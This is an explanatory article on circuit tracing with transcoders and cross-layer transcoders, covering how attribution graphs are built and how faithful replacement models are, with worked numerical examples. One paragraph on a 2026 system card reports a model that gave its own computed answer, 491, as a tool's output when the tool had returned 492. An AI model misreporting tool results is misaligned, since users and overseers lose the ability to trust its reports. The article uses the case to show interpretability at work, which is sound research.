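# Circuit tracing through replacement models: how far a trained copy can explain the original network

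## Why researchers study a replacement model instead of the network itself

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can follow. Researchers train a more readable substitute for some parts of the language model, the *original network*, and study the resulting *replacement model* instead of analyzing the original directly. They then draw an *attribution graph* for one prompt, a diagram whose arrows show how much each of the substitute's components contributed to the others and to the output. The graph describes the original network only to the extent that the replacement model computes in the same way.

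Developers can inspect every number in the original network at every step of its computation, but they lack a way to divide those numbers into units that a person can understand. Researchers therefore study a replacement model instead.

### How a language model produces its next word

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. The software running the model picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

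These models are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of layers to produce the scores. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then updates the list at every token position in two steps. First, the attention layer moves information between positions. If a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, attention layers can carry information about Dallas to the end of the prompt, where the answer has to appear. Then the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer passes the list at each position separately through a large collection of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and, roughly speaking, produces an output only if the sum is high enough.

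Neither step overwrites what was there before. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates in a form that comes to this:

x_mid = x_pre + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x_pre is the list of numbers at one position as it enters the layer, and the attention heads are units that work side by side within the attention layer. Each step only adds to the list, so at any depth it is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have contributed. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and say that layers "read from" it and "write to" it. Since it is a sum, they can separate it into its terms and measure how much each one contributed. This doesn't work through the MLP layers, because a neuron's response to one contribution depends on all the others that arrive with it.

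### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are the obvious units to start from, and they worked fairly well in image-recognition networks, where earlier researchers found circuits of neurons that seem to represent meaningful visual concepts. They have been less useful in language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that neurons in these models are often polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things. A hypothetical neuron might be active on legal citations, Korean text and the names of fruit, so knowing that it was active on a given prompt would explain very little.

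The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A language model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. This can work because any one passage involves only a few of those concepts, so they seldom interfere with each other. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Ameisen and colleagues present it as one. But researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, which make a network harder to interpret whatever their cause.

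If concepts are spread across groups of neurons, researchers need to find those groups. To do this, they train an auxiliary network that has many more units than the layer it describes, and they penalize it for having more than a few units active at once. The resulting units are called *features*. Each is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept people can name. In the replacement models that Ameisen and colleagues trained, on the order of a hundred features are active at a token position, out of hundreds of thousands to millions in total.

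To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and look for what those passages have in common. Dunefsky and colleagues instead calculated which vocabulary tokens would directly activate one feature in the small language model GPT-2 most strongly, and got "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They concluded that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames. Like most feature labels, this one is reasonable but a little loose, since "-chenko" is a Ukrainian ending and "-oglu" a Turkish one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe features that range from specific words to sentiments and plans, and they admit that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

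Ameisen and colleagues stress that researchers can still learn something by running the rest of their method on raw MLP neurons, without a replacement model. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a system that automatically groups and describes the nodes of attribution graphs, does this in its experiments. Its circuits consist of input tokens, MLP neurons and outputs, and it leaves the original network's forward computation unchanged. Training a replacement model is therefore optional, but Ameisen and colleagues found that it made circuits clearer and smaller, by enough to justify the training.

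### Autoencoders describe a state, transcoders imitate a computation

The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It receives the list of numbers at one place in the network, expresses it through a few active features, and tries to reproduce the same list. A *transcoder* looks almost identical from the inside. It receives the input of an MLP layer, also expresses it through a few active features, and tries to produce what the MLP layer would have produced from that input. Leaving aside the penalty that keeps most features silent, the two kinds of training minimise different errors:

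SAE: the squared distance between SAE(x) and x

Transcoder: the squared distance between TC(x) and MLP(x)

An SAE lists the concepts present in a layer's state. Training one SAE on the state before an MLP layer and another on the state after it gives two readable lists, but they do not show how the earlier concepts gave rise to the later ones. That happens through the neurons of the MLP layer. SAE features are typically combinations of very many neurons, so tracing a single feature's effect through the layer may involve too many neurons for anyone to follow.

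Before transcoders, researchers worked around this by changing an earlier feature and observing the later one, or by approximating the effect with gradients, which measure how sensitive the later feature is to small changes in the earlier one. Dunefsky and colleagues object that both methods give answers for one input only. Suppose that on some prompt a feature for Polish surnames matters for a later feature. Researchers can't tell from that prompt alone whether English surnames would also have activated the later feature, or whether the Polish feature is active on other prompts where the later one is not. Averaging over many prompts obscures what happened on any one of them.

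With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the link between two features at the same token position has a simple form. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to what it reads, and a decoder vector, which it writes to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j is

(activation of i) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

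where the dot stands for the product that measures how far two vectors point the same way. The activation depends on the prompt. The other factor does not change once training is over. With made-up numbers, if that factor is 0.5 and the Polish-surname feature has an activation of 4, it contributes 2 to the later feature. On a prompt without Polish surnames it contributes nothing, but the 0.5 is still there to read, and one can compare it with the corresponding number for English surnames. This is why circuit work prefers transcoders: the interaction between features becomes something a researcher can calculate, and it splits into a general part and a part specific to the prompt.

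Ameisen and colleagues report that the fixed connections are often harder to interpret on their own than graphs for single prompts, because many of the connections interfere with one another. They used the connections to study how a model adds small numbers, but most of their work examines one prompt at a time.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder features, which are trained to imitate a computation, are harder to read than SAE features, which are trained to describe a state. They drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE at the same layer of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. They then shuffled the features and judged each one without knowing its origin. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, and were unsure about 8 in each group. The difference of three means little because the samples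 are small and the judges invented the method, but the results give no sign that transcoder features are harder to read.

### A right answer for its own reasons

The drawback of this method is that a replacement model may produce the same outputs as the original network through a different computation. Suppose a baker always takes her loaves out at the right moment but cannot explain how she knows. Her employer trains an apprentice to take loaves out when she does, and after some months the two agree nearly every time. The apprentice says he goes by the colour of the crust. That is true of him, but the baker may have been going by the smell. With the same oven and flour, colour and smell change together, so nobody would notice the difference. With a darker flour, colour and smell would no longer match in the same way, and the apprentice and the baker might disagree.

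A replacement model is trained to match the outputs of the original network's MLP layers, but it can produce the same outputs in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues say that their replacement model "may use different mechanisms" from the original network, and they call the degree to which the two agree in their internal steps *mechanistic faithfulness*. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses about the original network, which they test by intervening on that network.

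### From 2024 to the present

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and worked out how to trace circuits through them. They credit the idea of the transcoder to two earlier groups, who proposed it but did not explore it. They tested their method on a circuit in GPT-2 that other researchers had already studied. The circuit handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation needs a number greater than 11.

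On 27 March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers that gave the method its present form. Ameisen and colleagues described the method and tested it on an 18-layer research model. Their main change was the *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which makes the resulting circuits much simpler. Lindsey and colleagues then used a CLT with 30 million features to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model released in October 2024. Their case studies included two-step factual reasoning and the planning of rhymes. They estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that the published examples are the successes. The case studies therefore show that certain mechanisms occur, but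 not how common they are.

Outsiders could not repeat the work on Haiku because its internals are not public. Anthropic partly addressed this on 29 May 2025, when *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate and explore a graph for their own prompt without writing code.

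On 6 August, Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced a joint review by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode. In the review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups had independently rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. The behaviours these groups could study in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku, and in many cases the transcoders missed too much of the computation for anyone to trace the important circuits. Visitors to Neuronpedia had by then generated more than 7,000 graphs.

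Since then, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has used transcoder circuits and the open library to study planning. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains transcoders for a model that takes images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, but each graph explains a single feature at a single step rather than a whole image. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes a new way to allocate active features across a CLT's layers.

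Developers have used attribution graphs to some extent to check their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February, describes applying them to selected transcripts. Anthropic built these graphs using a crosscoder, a related kind of sparse network, rather than transcoders. In one case, a software tool had returned the wrong result, 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, as the tool's output. The graph traced the 491 to an answer the model had already computed while processing the question. Two months later, Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview that lists SAE features and several newer techniques among its recurring methods for examining the model's internals, but not attribution graphs.

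## How a transcoder is trained and how closely it copies the network

To train a transcoder, researchers run a large amount of text through the original network, record the inputs and outputs of each MLP layer, and adjust the transcoder until it can predict the outputs from the inputs. The original network does not change. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A per-layer transcoder is a simpler version with fewer connections.

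### The encoder, the threshold and the decoders

A CLT has one layer of features for each MLP layer of the original network. The features at layer ℓ read x^ℓ, the residual stream at one token position, and their activations are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

The encoder W_enc^ℓ is a table of numbers in which each row is one feature's encoder vector. Multiplying it by x^ℓ gives one number for each feature, which is high if the residual stream contains what the feature responds to. JumpReLU compares that number with a threshold learned separately for each feature. It leaves numbers above the threshold unchanged and sets lower ones to zero. If the threshold is 0.8, an input of 1.3 gives an activation of 1.3, and an input of 0.7 gives an activation of 0.

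Since features also write to later layers, the CLT's prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Each W_dec is a decoder, a table of the vectors that one layer's features add to the predicted output of the same layer or a later one. In a four-layer network, a layer-2 feature has a separate vector for each of layers 2, 3 and 4. If the feature's activation is 1.3, it adds 1.3 times the corresponding vector to the prediction for each of those layers.

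A per-layer transcoder keeps only the last term of that sum. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, which presents an open library for training CLTs, write its prediction in a form that comes to this:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^ℓ a^ℓ + b^ℓ

Here b^ℓ is a list of constants that does not depend on the input.

Ameisen and colleagues added the extra decoders because language models often do the same thing at several layers in a row. In many models the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so later layers have to amplify early information to keep it from becoming relatively small. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced all of them to features in layer 1. This is much easier to read, but the original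 network may go through the steps that the CLT skips.

### What the training rewards

Training minimises the sum of two quantities, one for accuracy and one for sparsity. The reconstruction loss measures accuracy:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

where y^ℓ is the true output of the MLP layer and Σ_ℓ means a sum over all layers. At each layer, one subtracts the true output from the prediction, squares every number in the result and adds them up. Since every layer has its own term, a CLT can't achieve a low loss by getting only the last layer right. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this also keeps the CLT closer to the original network's internal steps, though they say it doesn't guarantee it.

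The sparsity penalty discourages activity:

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

In this formula, a_i^ℓ is the activation of feature i at layer ℓ, and ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the length of all that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Researchers choose the numbers λ and c. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1. A feature adds about 0.46 λ to the penalty if the product inside the brackets is 0.5, about 0.995 λ if it is 3, and barely more if it is 6. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features, and increasing an already strong activation adds little to it. The image-model transcoders in *DifFRACT* use a simpler penalty, the sum of the activations, so doubling an activation doubles its contribution.

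The formula includes the decoder length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the predictions, by halving the activations and doubling the decoder vectors. *DifFRACT* prevents this by rescaling every decoder vector to length one after each training step.

A higher λ gives fewer active features and usually a less accurate copy. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an average in the low hundreds of active features per token, because graphs at that level looked interpretable to them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had to raise λ as they made the CLT larger to keep the number of active features from growing. Because a transcoder's sparsity is partly its makers' choice, its reconstruction error means little without the number of active features.

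### What the extra decoders cost

With the same number of features, a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders have encoders of the same size, but the CLT's decoders are much larger. A feature in the CLT's first layer has a decoder vector for every layer, while a feature in the last layer has only one, so the average number of vectors per feature is about half the number of layers. For the 18-layer research model, whose first layer has no MLP, the CLT has 17 layers and an average of nine decoder vectors per feature.

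Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computation needed to train CLTs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a CLT with 2 million features would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter model, a CLT with 5 million features, trained on three times as much text, would take an estimated 3,844 hours. Draye and colleagues have since trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. They also had to store the recorded inputs and outputs for that run, which they compressed from about 20 terabytes to around 4.

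A CLT's larger decoders don't necessarily mean it takes more compute to train, because it needs fewer features to reach a given level of performance. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. They still expect per-layer transcoders to give interesting results to groups that find them easier to build.

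### The fit of March 2025

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with 88 features active per token. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token. Normalising usually means dividing the squared error by the variance of the true outputs, so 0% is a perfect copy and 100% is no better than always guessing the average output.

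The Haiku copy was less accurate even though it had more features. Haiku is a more capable model, and Ameisen and colleagues found that its features often stood for richer abstractions, so there was probably more to copy. But the two CLTs also differed in their training text and in how the researchers set λ, and it's impossible to tell from the figures alone how much each difference contributed. Making the CLTs larger reduced the error for both models. The number of active features also fell for Haiku, but stayed about the same for the 18-layer model.

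These errors describe each layer's prediction when the layer receives its input from the original network. In a harder test on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers at once and let the replacement model run by itself. Its most likely next token matched the original network's in about 50% of cases. Per-layer transcoders and smaller CLTs did worse.

Ameisen and colleagues drew the test prompts from the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept only short passages where the original network predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. One passage ends "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". The confidence limit makes the test harder by removing what they call "boring" tokens, where almost any reasonable copy would agree with the original. Leaving out the original network's mistakes may make the test easier,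 if the network tends to be less certain when it is wrong. Because of this selection, the 50% figure doesn't estimate how often the two models would agree on ordinary text.

An error of 11.5% leads to disagreement half the time partly because errors compound. During training, every layer of the CLT reads a residual stream from the original network. In the full replacement, the second layer reads a residual stream that already contains the first layer's error, the third layer reads one that contains the errors of both, and so on. Each layer's predictions get worse because its inputs differ slightly from those it was trained on. The attention layers still run normally, but the errors can change which earlier tokens they take information from.

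Thresholds can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.8 and should receive an input of 0.85. If earlier errors lower that input to 0.75, the feature outputs zero, and its contributions to this layer and the later ones are missing. A small error can also change which token is ranked first. If the original network gives its most likely token a probability of 35% and the runner-up 32%, a slight disturbance is enough to reverse their order. Such small gaps are more common in a test that leaves out confident predictions.

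When researchers draw a graph for one prompt, they avoid this problem by adding each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. The output then matches the original exactly, however poor the transcoder is. The 50% figure is measured without these constants, so it shows what the features can do on their own.

### Why later figures are hard to compare

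Three works from 2026 report figures that could be compared with these. Draye and colleagues trained CLTs in March. In May, Mao, Zhao and colleagues used per-layer transcoders in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* to study how language models store and retrieve facts about a user. In June, *DifFRACT* applied transcoders to FLUX.1[schnell], an open image generator.

| Source | Network | Replacement | Measure | Result |
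|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | CLT | Reconstruction error | about 11.5% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | CLT | Same top token, varied text | about 50% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT | Reconstruction error | 21.7% |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | CLT | Explained variance | 70–80% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3 0.6B | Per-layer | Same top token, memory prompts | 98.7% |
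| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1[schnell] | Per-layer, part of the network | Share of a graph due to errors, image features | 30% |

The 98.7% and 50% figures can't be compared directly, because the tests behind them have little in common. Mao and colleagues gave the model 50 prompts for each of three tasks: extracting a fact from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from memory. Each prompt follows a fixed template and stops just before the answer, and they compared only the next token. In the second task, the instructions allow only four answers: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. A score of 98.7% means two disagreements in 150 prompts. The larger Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters each scored 97.3%, or four disagreements, and the one with 14 billion scored 98.7%.

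It is also unclear whether this figure was measured with the reconstruction errors added back, because Mao and colleagues don't say so either way in their description of the test. If the errors were added back, near-perfect agreement would follow almost automatically. Mao and colleagues use the result to argue that poor transcoders can't explain why they found no circuits for extracting or retrieving facts in the smallest model. Even if the replacement ran without the errors, the test would give limited support for that argument, because a replacement model could produce the right token on a narrow set of prompts and still lack the features that the original network uses for the task.

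Draye and colleagues report explained variance, which is one minus normalised error. Their CLTs explain 70–80% of the variance, leaving an error of 20–30%, which is close to the figure for Haiku and worse than the figure for the 18-layer model. But their networks, training text and numbers of features differed from Anthropic's, so we can't tell from these figures whose training method is better. The figures do suggest that a group outside Anthropic can now train CLTs of roughly similar quality on small open models. Draye and colleagues also report scores for their graphs. They tried training a CLT to raise one of these scores directly, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they went back to minimising reconstruction error as a substitute.

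Whole-model agreement can't be measured for *DifFRACT*, because its transcoders cover only part of the network. FLUX.1[schnell] has 19 blocks that process the image and the text prompt in separate streams, followed by 38 blocks that process them together. The case studies use 32 transcoders, one for each stream in the first 16 blocks. The 30% in the table is the share of a feature's input that comes from error nodes in a pruned graph. It includes both the transcoders' errors and what the graph-building procedure cut off. Features account for 46% of the input to image features and 84% of the input to text features, so the method explains text features much better.

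In image generation, the typical inputs to the network's MLP layers shift from one denoising step to the next, so the *DifFRACT* transcoders also receive the step number as an input. Without it, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

### Neurons that predict better and reconstruct worse

Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with the original network's own neurons. They made the neurons sparse by setting all activations below a chosen level to zero. The sparse neurons did much worse than either kind of transcoder on every measure.

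In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the comparison with an additional step. They kept the most active neurons in each MLP layer and set the rest to zero, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, this crude replacement was poor, as Ameisen and colleagues would have predicted. Its normalised error was above 100%. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction for each layer:

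ŷ = W_recon y + b

where y is the output of the remaining neurons. The correction can rescale and mix the numbers in that output and add a constant, but it can't detect anything new in the input.

They used KL divergence to measure how closely predictions matched the original network's. It is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. After the correction, the neurons matched the original network's predictions better than the transcoders did, but their reconstruction error was still higher. The other models they tested showed the same pattern. When they added a direct linear path from each layer's input to its output, the neurons' reconstruction error also fell below the transcoders', but their predictions did not improve.

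This comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons then did better. They describe applying the correction only to the neurons. The result shows that a replacement can be worse at reconstruction and better at prediction, but not that neurons are the better basis for prediction, since transcoders might catch up if they received a similar correction.

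A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an MLP layer outputs two numbers, 1 and 3, and the later layers use only the first. A replacement that outputs 1 and 0 has a squared error of 9 but doesn't change the prediction. One that outputs 0.5 and 3 has a squared error of 0.25 but halves the number the later layers use. Reconstruction error weights every part of the output equally, regardless of how later layers use it. The drop in reconstruction error without any gain in prediction suggests that real networks have many such unused parts, or at least parts that make little difference on the text tested.

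Researchers need different kinds of fidelity depending on what they want to learn. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that prediction matters more than reconstruction, because a replacement model should be able to account for the original's behaviour by itself. But reconstruction matters for an attribution graph, which breaks the computation into steps inside the network, because a lower reconstruction error means that features account for more of each layer's output. Neither accurate prediction nor low reconstruction error shows that the features produce that output in the same way as the neurons did.

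### Transcoder features that copy single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of individual neurons. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 with those of one neuron (1 would mean exactly the same direction). In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the features two-thirds of the way through the network were neuron features, but they accounted for 63.8% of all feature activations there. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

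Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked whether the remaining features correspond to anything in the original network. In one test, they trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting values, because a feature that reflects something real should appear both times. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Increasing the total to a million raised the number of matches only to 22,000, and slightly more than half of these were not neuron features. The transcoders in this test kept a fixed number of features active. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that transcoders with JumpReLU thresholds have a substantial number of recurring features that match no neuron, which they did not investigate.

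Another test compared how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in the input. For each layer, they calculated how much a slight change in each input number would change each output number in both. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. At least for small changes, nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP came from the features that copy neurons.

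Transcoders still find things that single neurons do not represent clearly. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular phrases, using 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase in the text that activated it most. For neurons, the share was close to zero. They also studied Gemma 3 4B translating the Russian word for "red" and found three polysemantic neurons, along with transcoder features that combined a few neurons into a unit for "red" alone. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when strongly active, but harder when weakly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original network represents the concepts that only the transcoder features pick out.

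Nearly all of this evidence comes from per-layer transcoders. The two cross-layer transcoders they examined also contained neuron features, but the more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections do not follow the original computation. The same pattern could also appear in a transcoder that does follow it, because a feature that stands for something the network does at several layers has no single neuron to resemble.

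## How an attribution graph is built for one prompt

When Ameisen and colleagues ran their replacement model by itself, its output differed from the original network's about half the time on their test. In those cases, a diagram of its computation would explain an output the original network never produced. To avoid this, researchers build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. It produces exactly the same output as the original network on that prompt, and the attribution graph is a diagram of how it does so.

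### Building the local replacement model

Researchers first run the original network on the prompt and record its internal values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes three changes they then make to the network.

The first is to swap the MLP layers for transcoder features, as in the ordinary replacement model.

The second change is to freeze two other parts of the network at their recorded values. One is the attention pattern, which sets how much information each attention head takes from each earlier token position. The pattern normally depends on the residual stream, but in the local replacement model, a head that took 70% of its information from the word "Digital" during the recorded run always takes 70% from it. The other is normalisation, in which the network divides the numbers in the residual stream by a measure of their overall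 size before a layer reads them. If it divided by 20 during the recorded run, the local replacement model always divides by 20.

The third change is to add the reconstruction errors back as constants. At every layer and token position, researchers subtract the transcoder's prediction from the true MLP output and store the difference. If the true output is (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.6, 1.2), the stored constant is (0.4, −0.2). Adding this constant to the prediction restores the true output, so the next layer receives the same residual stream as in the original network and errors do not build up from layer to layer.

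Even a transcoder that predicted zero everywhere would lead to a perfect match, because the constants would then contain the entire MLP output.

The same procedure works outside language models. For the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], *DifFRACT* builds a local replacement model for one prompt at one denoising step. This model reproduces the original outputs up to rounding errors.

### Why effects in the local model add up

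A relationship is linear if doubling a cause doubles its effect, and if the effects of several causes add up. Three parts of a transformer are not linear: the MLP neurons, the attention patterns and the normalisation. The local replacement model has no MLP neurons, and the other two are frozen, so one feature affects the next only through addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.

Features still have thresholds, so the linear quantity is a feature's preactivation (the value compared with the threshold), not its final activation. Removing a source always lowers the preactivation by exactly what that source contributed, but if the preactivation falls below the threshold, the activation drops to zero. *DifFRACT* therefore describes the interactions between features as linear only while the same set of features stays active.

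Since preactivations are linear, researchers can give every arrow, or edge, in the graph an exact number. For a source s and a target t, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and w_(s→t) is the virtual weight, the amount that one unit of the source's activation adds to the target's preactivation. For two per-layer features at the same token position, the direct part of this weight is the product of decoder and encoder vectors that Dunefsky and colleagues used. The full weight also includes what attention heads carry, and for a CLT it covers every layer the source writes to:

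w_(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (decoder vector of s for layer ℓ)ᵀ · J_ℓ · (encoder vector of t)

The sum runs over the layers from the source's layer to the one just before the target's. J_ℓ is a Jacobian matrix that describes how a vector written at layer ℓ reaches the target's layer and position, added up over all possible routes. The residual stream carries the vector forward unchanged, while each attention head on a route multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and the head's fixed transformation.

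The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4, and we want its effect on a feature at the end of the prompt that promotes words starting with D. The two features are at different positions, so only attention heads can connect them. With made-up numbers, one head would contribute 0.3 per unit of activation at full attention, but its attention weight is 0.5, so it contributes 0.15. A second head would contribute 0.5 at full attention, but its weight is 0.1, so it contributes 0.05. The virtual weight is the sum of these contributions, 0.2, and the edge is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

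Adding up all the edges that arrive at a feature gives its preactivation:

h_t = Σ_s A_(s→t)

If the target's preactivation is 1.3, the "Digital" feature accounts for 0.8 of it, and the other incoming edges account for the remaining 0.5.

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. A feature that is active at two token positions appears as two nodes. Edges start at tokens, features or error nodes, and end at features or outputs. Error nodes have no incoming edges because they are constants, so a path traced back to one stops there.

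*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library that computes the edges with one backward pass per target through the frozen network. Each pass gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on that target. This is faster than switching off features one at a time, and more accurate than the older gradient estimates. By default, the library includes the ten most likely next tokens as outputs, or fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability.

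### From direct effects to influence

A feature can affect the output both directly and through other features. To measure its total importance, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into the same target. They put the resulting shares, which sum to 1 for each target, in a table A with one row for each target and one column for each source.

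Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, because the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A³ covers three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any table unchanged when multiplied by it. The shortcut on the right works because (I − A) multiplied by (I + A + A² + …) leaves only I, as all the other terms cancel. The sum has an end, since edges only run forward through the network and no path can return to its start.

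Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a feature that makes the output less likely can have as much influence as one that makes it more likely. Influence therefore measures how much a node is involved, while the original edges show whether it makes the output more or less likely.

Consider a graph with one token, two features F1 and F2, and one output:

| Target | From the token | From F1 | From F2 | From error |
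|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.75 | – | – | 0.25 |
| F2 | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Output | – | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

F2 affects the output only directly, so its influence is 0.6. F1 has a direct path and a path through F2:

Influence of F1 = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5

The token reaches the output only through F1:

Influence of the token = 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375

The errors enter at three places:

Error entering F1: 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125

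Error entering F2: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

Error entering the output: 0.2

The errors have a total influence of 0.625. This and the token's 0.375 add up to 1 because every path to the output starts at either a token or an error.

### Two scores for how much a graph explains

The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. In the example it is 0.375. Ameisen and colleagues likewise note that the total influence of the token nodes in an unpruned graph equals the replacement score.

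The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from something other than error, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) defines it similarly, as a share of incoming edges weighted by influence. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so the average covers F1, F2 and the output. The output gets a weight of 1, following the pruning procedure of Ameisen and colleagues, which weights output nodes by their probability.

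| Node | Input not from error | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| F2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Sum | | 2.1 | 1.475 |

Completeness = 1.475 / 2.1 ≈ 0.70

The two scores differ because completeness counts input from a feature as fully explained, even if error partly drives that feature. The output gets 60% of its input from F2, and completeness counts all of it as explained. But half of F2's input is error, so the replacement score excludes half of that 60%, and then a quarter of the remainder at F1.

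The replacement score depends on path length. Suppose the nodes form a chain from a token to the output, and each node after the token receives 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from error. Completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 with one feature between the token and the output, but 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 with three.

Ameisen and colleagues published both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

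| Replacement | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

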